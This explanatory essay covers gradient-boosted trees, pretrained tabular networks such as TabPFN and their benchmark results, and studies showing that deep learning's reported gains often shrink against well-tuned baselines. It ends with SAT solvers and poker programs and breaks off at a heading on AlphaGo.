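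The next tree fits the new errors, which are −5, 5, −15 and 15. Another question about temperature would not help, because these errors average zero on both cool and hot days. They average −10 on weekdays and 10 at weekends, so the tree splits the days that way, and the sum of the squared errors falls to 100. More one-question trees cannot reduce it further. The weekend adds 10 sales on a cool day and 30 on a hot day, but a sum of one-question trees has to add the same amount on both. Trees with two questions can add a different amount on each.

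After m rounds, the prediction for a row x is

F<sub>m</sub>(x) = F<sub>m−1</sub>(x) + η·h<sub>m</sub>(x)

where h<sub>m</sub> is the newest tree and η sets how much of its correction to apply. The example used η = 1. Engineers usually choose something smaller, such as 0.1, and add hundreds of trees, so that no single tree can follow the quirks of a few rows too closely. They stop when predictions for rows held back from training no longer improve. With squared errors, the error on each row shows which way its prediction should move, and how far. Each round is therefore a step of gradient descent that adds a tree instead of adjusting weights, which is why people also call the method gradient boosting. The most popular programs for it are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost.

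### Why trees were ahead in 2022

In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022), Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux compared three tree methods with four neural networks, two of them Transformers, on 45 datasets. They limited the training data to 10,000 rows and tried about 400 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset. The tree methods performed better however many combinations the researchers tried, and also ran faster. Most earlier papers on new networks for tables had claimed that the networks matched or beat trees, but most of those networks did badly on datasets their inventors had not used.

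Grinsztajn and colleagues then altered the datasets to find out why trees did better. One cause was that real tables contain abrupt changes. For example, a benefit may stop at an income of exactly 20,000. A tree can easily represent such a jump because its prediction is constant on each side of a question, while a network trained by gradient descent tends to fit smooth curves. To test this, the researchers smoothed the answers in the training data by averaging each one with those of similar rows. A little smoothing made the trees markedly less accurate but hardly affected the networks, which suggests that the trees had been using irregular detail that the networks missed.

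Useless columns were another cause. When the researchers removed the least informative half of the columns, boosted trees predicted almost as well, so typical tables contain many columns that add little. A tree picks the most helpful column for each question and mostly ignores the rest. A simple network starts with random weights on every column and has to learn from limited data to ignore the useless ones.

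The remaining explanation is that standard networks are rotation invariant, which means they learn equally well if someone mixes the columns together. Suppose we put age and income on the same scale and replace them with their sum and their difference. No information is lost, and a network can undo the mixing because each of its neurons starts by taking a weighted sum of the inputs. A tree would need a long series of questions to determine whether someone's income is above 40,000. But real tables aren't mixed this way, because somebody recorded income in its own column when income by itself was likely to matter. Trees take advantage of this, while a network that treats all mixtures alike has to learn it from the data. That gets harder with every useless column, since each one adds more mixtures to rule out.

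Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, judged that only 12 of the datasets in the 2022 benchmark met their criteria, such as coming from a real prediction task. The exact size of the trees' lead in 2022 is therefore uncertain, but trees also did well on the stricter selection of datasets.

### A network that practises on invented tables

The networks in the 2022 comparison started from random weights and learned from one table at a time. A network trained on ten thousand rows about bank loans may learn something about loans, but it learns little about what tables are usually like. TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann, Frank Hutter and others published in 2023, is instead a Transformer trained once on a huge number of artificial tables. It then predicts from a new table without further training.

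*TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report from Prior Labs, the company that now develops the system, describes how its generator makes a training table. The generator sets the number of rows and columns and draws a random diagram of which variables influence which. It fills the variables at the start of the diagram with random numbers and calculates the others from them using randomly chosen functions. Then it picks some variables as the columns and one as the answer to predict. In training, the network receives all the rows but only some of the answers. It predicts the missing ones, and gradient descent adjusts its weights. A user then gives the trained network a real table in which only some rows have answers, and it fills in the rest in one pass.

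This approximates Bayesian prediction, which averages over every process that could have produced the table:

p(y | x, D) = Σ<sub>h</sub> p(y | x, h) · p(h | D)

Here D is the set of rows with known answers, x is a new row, y is its answer, and h is a possible process. A process counts for more the more often the generator uses it and the better it fits the rows in D.

For example, suppose half of the generator's tables follow a rule that gives the right answer 90% of the time. In the other half, the answers are coin tosses, so the rule is right 50% of the time. A new table has three rows with known answers, and the rule is right about all three. The chance of that is 0.9³ = 0.729 if the table follows the rule and 0.5³ = 0.125 if it does not. The probability that the table follows the rule is therefore 0.729/(0.729 + 0.125), or about 0.85. The probability that the rule is right about a fourth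 row is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 0.84.

Training pushes the network towards the Bayesian answer without any need to list the possible processes or add them up explicitly. Among the training tables in which the rule is right about three rows, it is also right about the fourth 84% of the time, so a network that gives any other probability gets a worse score on average.

The network may do badly on real tables if they come from processes that the generator of its artificial tables rarely or never imitates. Much of the progress since 2023 has come from making the artificial tables more varied. For instance, TabPFN-2.5 had trouble with quantities that oscillate quickly, and Prior Labs dealt with this by changing the functions in the generator. *Beyond Foundation Models* (Chistyakov, Sergazinov and Babenko, 2026) reports that several generators also use decision trees as some of their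 functions. The networks therefore get a lot of practice with the kind of jump that they handled poorly in 2022.

The original TabPFN could handle only about 1,000 rows of clean numbers. In 2025, the second version handled 10,000 rows and became the first system of its kind to beat carefully tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks. TabPFN-3, released in May 2026, accepts a million rows. Its predecessor kept a separate representation of every cell in the table, which came to require too much computing power. TabPFN-3 compresses each row into a single list of numbers and uses attention to compare new rows with labelled ones. To classify a new row, it takes a weighted vote over the labels of the labelled rows, giving the most similar rows the most weight. Kernel methods work similarly, but their measure of similarity is fixed in advance, while TabPFN-3's is learned. Léo Grinsztajn, first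 author of the TabPFN-3 report, also led the 2022 study of why trees did better than neural networks.

### The results on TabArena

TabArena is a public benchmark that its maintainers update as new methods appear. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51. They tried about 200 combinations of settings for each conventional method and also tested ensembles, which average the predictions of several versions of a method. At the launch in June 2025, tree-based methods were still strong contenders. Conventional neural networks had caught up when given enough time for tuning and ensembling, and pretrained networks like TabPFN were best on small tables.

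Scores on TabArena are Elo ratings, as in chess. A method rated d points above another should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>) of their comparisons, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The scores below come from Prior Labs' report *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026). RealMLP is a conventional neural network trained from scratch on each table.

| Method | Elo | Training time, seconds per 1,000 rows | Prediction time, seconds per 1,000 rows |
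|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1631 | 1.3 | 0.38 |
| RealMLP, tuned ensemble | 1474 | 2,951 | 11.97 |
| LightGBM, tuned ensemble | 1404 | 417 | 2.64 |
| CatBoost, tuned ensemble | 1394 | 1,346 | 0.34 |
| CatBoost, default settings | 1355 | 5.9 | 0.02 |

TabPFN-3's lead over the best boosted trees corresponds to winning about 79% of comparisons, and TabPFN-3.5's to about 93%. The times come from different machines, so only large differences are meaningful. For tuned methods, the training time includes trying all the settings. The TabPFN times leave out the training on artificial tables, which Prior Labs did once for all users.

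Kong (2026), in *Mitra-v2*, reported in November that Amazon's Mitra-v2 network led all single models on TabArena, and attributed this to a broader mix of artificial training data. Amazon ran its own models, but the benchmark is public and others have had similar success on it.

Comparisons in particular fields mostly agree. *TabBioMed* (2026) tested 21 methods on 94 biomedical datasets. At least one pretrained network was among the top five on 88 of them, although trees and simpler methods often were too. In accounting, *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions* (Huang, 2026) found that Google's TabFM predicted changes in companies' earnings more accurately than several tree methods, though some of those were faster. Huang tested only this task and doubts that any type of model will be best everywhere.

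### Harder tables

TabArena splits each dataset at random into training and test rows. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) uses card fraud to explain why that can be misleading. An analyst looking for fraud in last year's payments can label some of them by hand and have a program classify the rest. A random split imitates this well, since the labelled and unlabelled payments come from the same period. But a bank that wants to block fraud as it happens can train a program only on past payments, and criminals may have changed their methods since. A random split would make that program look better than it is, so researchers need a temporal split, in which every test payment is later than every training payment.

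A grouped split keeps all rows about the same person, hospital or country together, in either the training data or the test data. It shows whether a program trained on data from ten hospitals will work in an eleventh.

Purucker and colleagues built BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes both kinds of split and tables with up to a million training rows. They examined 1,128 datasets, kept 142, and tested 11 methods, including three pretrained networks (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT). The pretrained networks were significantly better than all the conventional methods on half of the datasets, and at least one of them matched the conventional methods on another fifth. The pretrained networks did clearly worse on the other 42 datasets.

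The overall leaderboard was unfair to two of these networks, TabPFN-2.6 and TabDPT. The team did not run them on tables with more than 100,000 training rows and instead gave them the score of an untuned random forest, an older tree method. But TabICLv2 ran on all 22 of the largest tables and fell far behind the conventional methods there, as did TabPFN-3, which the team added for this part of the analysis. When the researchers analyzed several dataset properties together, only size and grouped splits significantly hurt the pretrained networks. These networks had also done poorly on temporal splits, mainly because 57% of the temporal datasets were very large, compared with 8% of the others.

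Some of the people who built BeyondArena work for Prior Labs and helped create TabPFN, and others helped create TabICLv2 and RealMLP. The team therefore had a stake in several of the competitors, but the results are more believable because they count against Prior Labs' product.

They also conflict with Prior Labs' earlier tests. A month before, the company had reported that TabPFN-3 beat boosted trees on 13 datasets with 100,000 to a million rows, even when the trees were tuned for eight hours. Prior Labs had chosen those datasets itself, limited them to 200 columns, and left out conventional neural networks. I give more weight to BeyondArena because it has more large datasets and a wider range of competing methods.

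TabPFN-3.5, which came out in September, ranks first overall on BeyondArena. According to Prior Labs, tuned conventional networks still lead on grouped, temporal and very large data, but by less than before. On grouped and temporal tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of them.

TabPFN-3.5's result on grouped data depends on whether it is given the column that identifies the group. BeyondArena removes this column from many grouped datasets so that methods don't rely on groups they will never see again. Conventional methods can still learn to cope with new groups, because their tuning tests them on groups they did not train on. A pretrained network has no such step. When Prior Labs restored the column, TabPFN-3.5 rose from sixth place to first on grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows, and from ninth to fourth on all grouped tables. Restoring it seems reasonable, since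 a real user would have the column. Prior Labs also gave the column to the other methods, most of which did not benefit, but it tried this only with their default settings.

### Where trees still win

RealMLP, a neural network, is often the best conventional method on BeyondArena's hardest data, so when TabPFN loses, it does not always lose to trees. On a version of an American Express dataset in *FTFM*, a 2026 paper on another pretrained network, RealMLP got about 5.5% of pairs wrong, CatBoost about 5.6% and TabPFN-3 about 6.2%. (Each pair contains one positive and one negative case, and the method has to say which is which.) CatBoost clearly won on another *FTFM* dataset, about employees' access to Amazon's computer systems, with 11.3% of pairs wrong, compared with 12.8% for RealMLP and 14.9% for TabPFN-3.

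Boosted trees have also improved, with help from the kind of artificial tables used to train their neural competitors. Chistyakov and colleagues took 4,000 such tables from the generator behind TabICLv2 and tried up to 4,000 combinations of settings for boosted trees and other conventional methods on each. They then picked a small set of combinations that worked well together. LightGBM, with 25 combinations chosen this way and some automatically constructed extra columns, came seventh out of 58 methods on BeyondArena, ahead of RealMLP and TabPFN-3. The six methods above it were all pretrained networks, but it beat one of them, NVIDIA's Kumo-Tabular, on grouped, temporal and large data.

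The improved trees took 4.4 milliseconds to predict one row on an ordinary processor. TabPFN-3 took 243 to 3,308 milliseconds, depending on how much earlier computation it could reuse. The difference would matter to a company that checks thousands of payments a second, but not to a hospital that assesses a few hundred patients a day. Companies also have to pay to use TabPFN-3.5 in their products, while the main programs for boosted trees are free. SAP, the German business-software company, completed its purchase of Prior Labs in July, as Stan reported in *SAP's EUR 1bn bet on AI is about tables, not chatbots* (2026).

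For a table of 5,000 rows, a pretrained network is now the better first choice if speed is not a priority. Boosted trees are still a sensible first choice for tables with millions of rows or when answers are needed very quickly, though trying both methods takes little effort.

### Why the lead ended

The trees' lead was real, and for years, tuning the existing networks for longer did not close it. Making them much bigger probably would not have either. The second version of TabPFN, the first to beat tuned trees, had only 7 to 11 million parameters, far fewer than AlexNet had in 2012. The change was in where the training data came from.

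Large language models are further evidence that size was not enough. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Czarnecki (2026) gave a leading language model whole tables as text and asked it to predict the missing answers in one go, without tools. Across 31 datasets, the language model was the only one of nine methods that got worse as the number of columns grew. With tools, though, a language model could write a program that trains boosted trees.

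Scaling helped once the new approach existed. TabPFN-3 was trained on more than eight trillion tokens, and TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters, about four times as many as TabPFN-3. This fits Gundlach and colleagues' estimates for language models, in which a new design brought a gain that grew with scale, while years of small refinements added much less.

TabPFN only partly fits Sutton's bitter lesson. It relies on learning and a lot of computing, as he recommends, but its developers also built a great deal of human knowledge about tables, such as the idea that some columns cause others, into its artificial training data rather than the network. Sutton warned that built-in knowledge tends to limit how far a method can improve, but the developers can keep improving the program that generates the data, and the network can still learn anything that program produces.

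In 2022, the evidence was a good reason for a bank to use boosted trees, but not for researchers to stop working on neural networks for tables. The team that produced it instead set out three challenges for anyone designing such a network. Many people had already tried and failed by then, and nothing in the benchmark results suggested that a solution was close.

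## How often does deep learning's advantage survive a fair comparison?

When outside researchers repeat a comparison with a stronger baseline (the existing or simpler method that the new one has to beat), deep learning's advantage usually shrinks and sometimes disappears. Early neural networks for tabular data, for example, often did worse in independent tests than in their inventors' papers, and the same has happened in several other fields. But deep learning clearly won two of the strictest tests, in predicting the shapes of proteins and forecasting the weather.

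### Thirty-six papers from leading journals

Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, took 36 prediction tasks from papers in Nature, Science, Cell and related journals. Each paper presented a new deep learning method for the physical or life sciences. The researchers gave the tasks to Claude Opus 5, a large language model, which had to write a program that would train its own predictor on ordinary processors within 30 minutes. They then calculated how much of the published network's gain the program recovered:

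share recovered = (baseline's score − trivial score) / (network's score − trivial score)

The trivial score comes from a predictor that ignores the details of each case, such as one that always predicts the average of the training data. The baselines recovered a median of 95.5% of the gain, and they matched or beat the network on 12 of the 36 tasks. The mean was lower, at 85.7%, because the baselines recovered less than half of the gain on six tasks. The inputs for all six were raw sequences, structures written as text, or atomic coordinates, although the baselines did well on some other tasks with such inputs.

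The published networks were still ahead on the other 24 tasks, and a baseline can recover 95% of a network's gain over the trivial predictor and have a much larger error than the network. On the task of predicting the energies of carbon chains, the trivial predictor's error was 11.2 and the network's was 0.25. A baseline that recovered 95% of that gain would have an error of 0.80, about three times the network's.

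Some of the baselines were not very simple either. Claude could choose its own method and, for most tasks, see the score it had to match, though not the test answers. Of the 157 programs that produced a score, 47 used PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, so the study is better evidence against elaborate new designs than against neural networks. Claude is also a product of deep learning, so the main rival to these specialised networks was a program written in one attempt by a more general network.

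### How an untuned baseline creates a gain

A comparison can mislead when the baseline is missing or badly tuned, test data has leaked into training, or researchers report only the results they like. Recommender systems, which suggest products or films, show how much tuning matters.

A simple recommender suggests items similar to those a customer already has. One measure of how similar two items are is

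similarity = (buyers of both) / (√(buyers of one × buyers of the other) + h)

where h is a setting that reduces the influence of rarely bought items. Suppose a customer has bought a tent and an unusual lantern. The tent and a sleeping bag have 100 buyers each, including 60 who bought both, so with h = 0 their similarity is 60/100 = 0.6. Only one other person has bought the lantern, and that person is also the only buyer of a certain cookbook. The similarity of the lantern and the cookbook is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the program recommends the cookbook because of a coincidence. With h = 10, the cookbook's score falls to 0.09 and the sleeping bag's only to 0.55, so the program recommends the sleeping bag.

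Suppose researchers hide one purchase by each of 1,000 customers and count how often a method includes the hidden purchase in its top five suggestions. A new network succeeds 690 times and the simple method with h = 0 succeeds 640 times, so the researchers report a gain of 50. If they had tried several values of h on other customers and used the best one, the simple method might have succeeded 695 times, five more than the network.

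Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, found a real case much like this. The inventors of a network called CMN had left out h when they compared it with the simple method. After tuning, the simple method found the hidden item for 69.7% of users in Pinterest data, compared with 68.7% for CMN. On data from the review site Epinions, CMN beat the tuned similarity methods by finding the item for 42% of users, but recommending the most popular items to everybody found it for 54%.

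The researchers started with 18 conference papers on deep learning for recommendations. They could reproduce only seven, and tuned simple methods often beat six of those. A longer study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 deep learning methods. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) reported that researchers shared their code more often but still failed to tune their baselines. Most of those baselines were other recent networks. If one network beat only an untuned simple method, the next can beat that network and still be worse than the simple method would be with tuning.

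### Solving the equations of fluids

Engineers predict how air or water will flow by solving equations on a grid of cells in short time steps. Many researchers have trained neural networks to do this faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, and judged that 60 of them (79%) had used a weak baseline.

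Many of these papers compared a fast, rough network with a slow, precise standard program. But the standard program can also trade accuracy for speed by using fewer cells. In two dimensions, making the cells eight times wider leaves 1/64 as many and often allows time steps eight times longer, which cuts the work by a factor of about 500. McGreivy and Hakim therefore require a comparison at equal accuracy or equal running time, against a numerical method that is efficient for the equation being solved.

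When ten of the comparisons were repeated with stronger baselines, the standard methods did better in seven. The most cited paper had reported that its network was up to 1,000 times faster than a numerical method on a grid of 64 × 64 cells. The network was seven times faster than a better method on a 7 × 7 grid. The second most cited paper had reported that its network was 24 times faster than its baseline, but the network was ten times slower than the stronger one. These figures exclude the time needed to produce the training data and train the network.

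McGreivy and Hakim looked for selective reporting in papers on physics-informed neural networks, which are trained to satisfy the equations directly and are known to be slower than standard methods on this type of problem. In a random sample of 60 such papers, only five gave the relative speed in the abstract, and only seven gave it anywhere. Of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform standard methods, 61 reported this in the abstract. Some researchers may have left out a slow result because they assumed it was common knowledge, but a newcomer who reads the papers will still get the wrong impression of the networks' speed.

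### Predicting the effects of gene changes

Biologists can turn a gene in a cell up or down and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. They cannot test every combination of genes, so several groups have trained foundation models on data from millions of cells, partly to predict the results of such experiments. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five of these foundation models and two other deep networks in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*.

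To predict the effect of altering two genes at once, the baseline added their separate effects. For example, suppose the activity of some third gene is normally 5 on a logarithmic scale, rises to 6 when biologists alter gene A, and to 7 when they alter gene B. If they alter both, the baseline predicts 6 + 7 − 5 = 8. All seven networks had much larger errors than this baseline. For genes that nobody had altered in the training data, none of the networks in the test could consistently beat a baseline that always predicted the average response. The researchers had asked the networks' inventors to check the code, which makes mistakes in running the networks less likely.

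The result depends partly on how researchers measure error. If a change affects only 20 of 1,000 genes, a prediction can miss all 20, which are the ones the biologist wants to know about, and still have a low average error. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* used 14 datasets to find which measures can separate good predictions from uninformative ones. On those measures, deep networks beat the average and linear baselines, and in some cases the additive one.

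Newer comparisons disagree about which method is best:

- Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VCBench*, tested nine methods. In one ranking, for unfamiliar cell lines and donors, two neural networks came first and a simple additive model came third.
- Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, found that a network called PerturbNet was better than others at identifying which genes respond. No method coped consistently with new types of cell.
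- Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, got the best overall results from a random forest, an older tree method, using a public catalogue of what genes do. They ran every method with its default settings, so tuning might change the order.

Panagopoulos and colleagues also found a fault in how researchers score these methods. Many methods predict one typical cell, and the scoring software copies that prediction many times as if it came from many cells, which makes tiny effects look statistically significant. On the measure most affected, counting more genes changed which method won in 87% of cases.

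*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review that covers both sides, concludes that "the jury is still out". Biologists currently have no good reason to prefer a large network before trying a simple method on the same data.

### Forecasting and leaked test data

*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested five Transformers on long-range forecasts of things like electricity use and traffic, for which Transformers seemed to be the best method at the time. A one-layer model that calculates each future value as a weighted sum of past values did better on all nine datasets, mostly by 20–50%. For exchange rates, even repeating the last known value beat all five Transformers.

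Earlier papers had missed this because their simple baselines predicted one step at a time and used each prediction to make the next, so errors built up. The Transformers predicted the whole period at once, which a simple model can also do. Zeng and colleagues suspected that predicting this way explained most of the Transformers' gains.

Developers have since pretrained forecasting networks on large collections of data from many fields, which makes leakage more likely. Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches a model during training, so that the test partly measures memory. It can also happen indirectly, for example when the training data include another sensor's record of the same weather on the same days. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a checklist for scientists who use machine learning, notes that researchers in different disciplines keep making the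 same errors, and includes a section on leakage.

*Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites a count of 401 datasets that researchers had used to test 22 pretrained forecasting networks. Only about 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any of the networks' training data. A dataset counts as exposed if just one of the 22 networks trained on it, so the problem is smaller than that figure suggests. Estimates of how much exposure affects measured error differ widely. The same paper cites evidence that an overlap of 0.1% can change the average error by 8 to 29 percentage points. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026), which deliberately added copies of series to the training data, treats the effect as small in forecasting.

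Researchers can avoid the problem by using data that did not exist when the network was trained. *Foundation or Formula?* generates new series, and *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) tests the forecasts of networks released in 2025 on data from 1 January 2026 onward. The networks may still have trained on similar series from earlier years, but that advantage is legitimate because pretraining is meant to let networks learn from such series.

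### Two strict tests that deep learning won

CASP, a contest in predicting protein shapes, avoids most of these faults. The organisers use proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so entrants cannot have trained on the answers. Each team tunes its own method, and independent assessors score all the entries the same way. McGreivy and Hakim recommend CASP as a model for other fields.

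DeepMind's AlphaFold won the CASP14 protein-structure prediction contest in 2020. According to the team's 2021 paper in Nature, its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next-best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The runner-up, from David Baker's laboratory, also used neural networks, so older methods were already behind.

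In weather forecasting, the baseline was a physics-based forecast that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had been improving for decades. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a neural network it published in 2023, on weather records up to 2017 and tested it on 2018. GraphCast was more accurate than the Centre's main forecast on 90% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time, and it produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute.

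DeepMind ran that test itself, but the Centre then reached a similar view. It has run its own learned model, AIFS, operationally since February 2025, and that July it added a version that gives a range of possible outcomes. Both run alongside the physics-based system. Learned models still depend on physics, because they train on a record of past weather that scientists reconstructed with a physics-based model, and their starting conditions come from a similar process. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that the Centre's physics-based forecast was still better at predicting record-breaking heat, cold and wind.

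Protein and weather researchers had decades of carefully collected data about what they wanted to predict. But the foundation models in the gene experiments had trained mostly on unaltered cells. Only a linear model trained on similar experiments in another type of cell consistently beat the other methods at predicting the effect of altering a new gene. Some of the networks may therefore have lost because of their training data rather than their design.

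### How representative are these studies?

| Study | How the researchers chose what to test | Result with stronger baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Ellington and colleagues | First set they found with public data that covered eight fields | Baselines matched or beat 12 of 36 networks |
| McGreivy and Hakim | Mostly highly cited papers on simple fluid problems | Standard methods won 7 of 10 repeated comparisons |
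| Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues | Well-known networks for one problem | No network beat the baselines consistently |
| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | Papers from four conferences with usable code and data | Simple methods often beat 6 of 7 networks |
| Zeng and colleagues | Five recent Transformers for one problem | The linear model beat all five |

Deep learning did best in the study that covered the most fields. That may be partly because researchers tend to re-examine a subject when they already suspect a problem. A study that finds the original claims were fair is also harder to publish. None of these samples is random, and McGreivy and Hakim left out weather forecasting, where deep learning has done well, so the share of inflated claims in all applied deep learning could be much lower than 79%.

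The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that papers proposing a new network for an applied problem often exaggerate its advantage. A scientist should discount such a claim until someone has tested the network against a well-tuned rival. A paper that used a weak baseline has not proved its case, but its network may still be better, as it was in three of the ten comparisons that McGreivy and Hakim repeated.

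Other methods have had the same problem. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues mention a 2009 analysis of document search, from before deep learning took over, which concluded that years of reported improvements "don't add up". A survey of machine learning in general, which McGreivy and Hakim cite, found reproducibility problems in 294 papers across 17 fields. Comparisons between neural networks can be inflated too. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes an attempt to replicate seven papers that claimed to have improved language models' reasoning through reinforcement learning. The improvements did not hold up, because the papers had understated how well the models did before the extra training.

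Gains reported in deep learning papers may still survive a fair comparison less often than gains in other papers, since the field is crowded and, as McGreivy and Hakim point out, many careers depend on machine learning being useful to science. None of these studies measures that difference. Ellington and colleagues could measure it by giving Claude 36 papers that propose new tree methods or probabilistic models and counting how many of the reported gains survive.

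## What have logic and search achieved, alone and combined with neural networks?

Programs based on logic and search have settled an open problem in mathematics and beaten professionals at six-player poker without a neural network. Both problems have rules that can be written down exactly. Combined with neural networks, the same methods have beaten champions at Go, solved olympiad geometry problems and checked new proofs. People disagree about which part of these combinations is responsible for the results. Researchers can partly test this by removing or replacing one part and measuring how the results change.

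### How a SAT solver works

Suppose you are planning a dinner. If Anna comes, Ben comes. If Anna comes, Carla comes. Ben and Carla refuse to be in the same room. Writing a, b and c for "Anna comes", "Ben comes" and "Carla comes", the conditions are

(not a or b), (not a or c), (not b or not c)

Each bracket is a clause, a list of options of which at least one must hold. A modern SAT solver starts with a guess, say that Anna comes. The first clause then has only one option left, that Ben comes, and the second has only one left, that Carla comes. Researchers call this step unit propagation. Now the third clause fails. The solver traces the conflict back to the guess about Anna and adds a new clause, (not a), which means Anna doesn't come. It can then guess that Ben comes, which rules out Carla, and every clause holds.

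The new clause saves little work here, but it would save a lot if the solver had already made guesses about 30 other guests. A simple search could run into the same conflict for each of the 2<sup>30</sup> (about a billion) combinations of those guesses. The learned clause rules out Anna in all of them at once. If the solver reaches a contradiction that does not depend on any guess, there is no solution, and the learned clauses form a proof that a separate program can check.

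Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, used SAT solvers to determine whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 for the answer. Each Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, gives two clauses. One requires at least one of the three numbers to be red, and the other requires at least one to be blue.

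The answer is no. A valid colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. In every valid colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 share one colour, and 625 and 7,800 share the other. But 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², so 7,825 can't have either colour.

To prove this, the team used one program to split the problem into a million parts and a solver like the one above to work through each part. This took about two days on 800 processor cores. The proof filled almost 200 terabytes, and a checking program verified it. Heule and colleagues call such proofs, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information". They do not know whether there is a proof that people could follow.

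Human skill still mattered, because the team's manual adjustments to the splitting rule for this problem cut the work from an estimated 300,000 core-hours to 35,000.

The main industrial use that Heule and colleagues mention is checking hardware designs. An engineer writes a formula that has a solution exactly when some sequence of inputs of a given length puts a chip into a forbidden state. A solution reveals a bug, and a proof that there is no solution means that no sequence of that length can cause the failure. Software installers also use SAT solvers to find versions of packages that work together, and Amazon uses related solvers to check whether customers' access rules expose their data. Deep learning is the wrong tool for the final check in these jobs because the customer wants a guarantee, which a network's prediction does not provide. A network could still help a solver decide what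 to guess first.

### Poker without deep learning

Before 2007, poker programs relied mostly on rules and estimates that experts had built in, and their makers admitted they were "nowhere close to solving full-scale poker", according to *SpinGPT* (2025). Counterfactual regret minimisation, introduced that year, let programs learn through practice much of what experts had supplied.

The program plays against copies of itself. In each situation it keeps a running total, called the regret, of how much better each action would have done than what the program achieved. After T rounds, the regret for action a is

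R(a) = Σ<sub>t=1…T</sub> [value of a in round t − value achieved in round t]

In the standard version, the program then plays each action with a probability proportional to its regret, and ignores actions whose regret is negative.

In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, suppose the program plays rock against paper and loses 1 point. Paper would have scored 1 point more by drawing, and scissors 2 points more by winning, so in the next round the program plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. Its opponent is adjusting too, so neither settles on one action. Averaged over many rounds, the program's play approaches using each action a third of the time, a strategy no opponent can beat in the long run.

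In poker, the program does the same calculation at every decision in a hand. "Counterfactual" refers to how the hand would have gone after a different action, which the program can work out because it knows how all its copies play. With two players who take turns going first, the average strategy provably approaches one that cannot lose in the long run, but there is no such guarantee with six players.

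Brown and Sandholm used the method for six players anyway in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. Their program, Pluribus, simplified the game by considering at most 14 bet sizes at a time and treating similar hands as identical when planning ahead. It computed a basic strategy in eight days on one 64-core server, for about $144 of computing time. During play it improved on this strategy by searching a few moves ahead, assuming that each player might switch between four ways of playing the rest of the hand.

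In 2019, thirteen professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker played 10,000 hands against the poker program Pluribus, five of them at a time. Pluribus won an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands (standard error 2.5), the big blind being the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and the program won 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands (standard error 1.5). Luck alone would produce results this good about 3% of the time in the first experiment and about 1% in the second. Each result is moderate evidence that Pluribus played better than the professionals, and together they are fairly convincing.

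Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus beat professionals at two-player poker in 2017. Neither Libratus nor Pluribus used deep learning, as SuperDataScience's *A.I. For Crushing Humans at Poker and Board Games* points out. Libratus needed around 15 million core-hours to develop its strategies. Pluribus needed 12,400, about 1,200 times fewer, for a game with more players. "I don't think anybody thought it would be that cheap," Brown told the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) says the main breakthrough was a new way of searching a limited number of moves ahead. A small group had therefore made very fast progress in two years without deep learning, using a new idea and less computing.

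Pluribus is consistent with Sutton's bitter lesson, which recommends search and learning, because it used both. It also shows that learning from experience does not require a neural network. But poker has short, exact rules, so a computer can play millions of practice hands with little computing power, whereas nobody can simulate a conversation or the workings of a kidney that way.

*SpinGPT* reported in 2025 that even leading language models could not play poker competently when simply prompted to. Newer models may do better, and one with access to a computer could write its own regret-minimising program.

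### AlphaGo with parts missing

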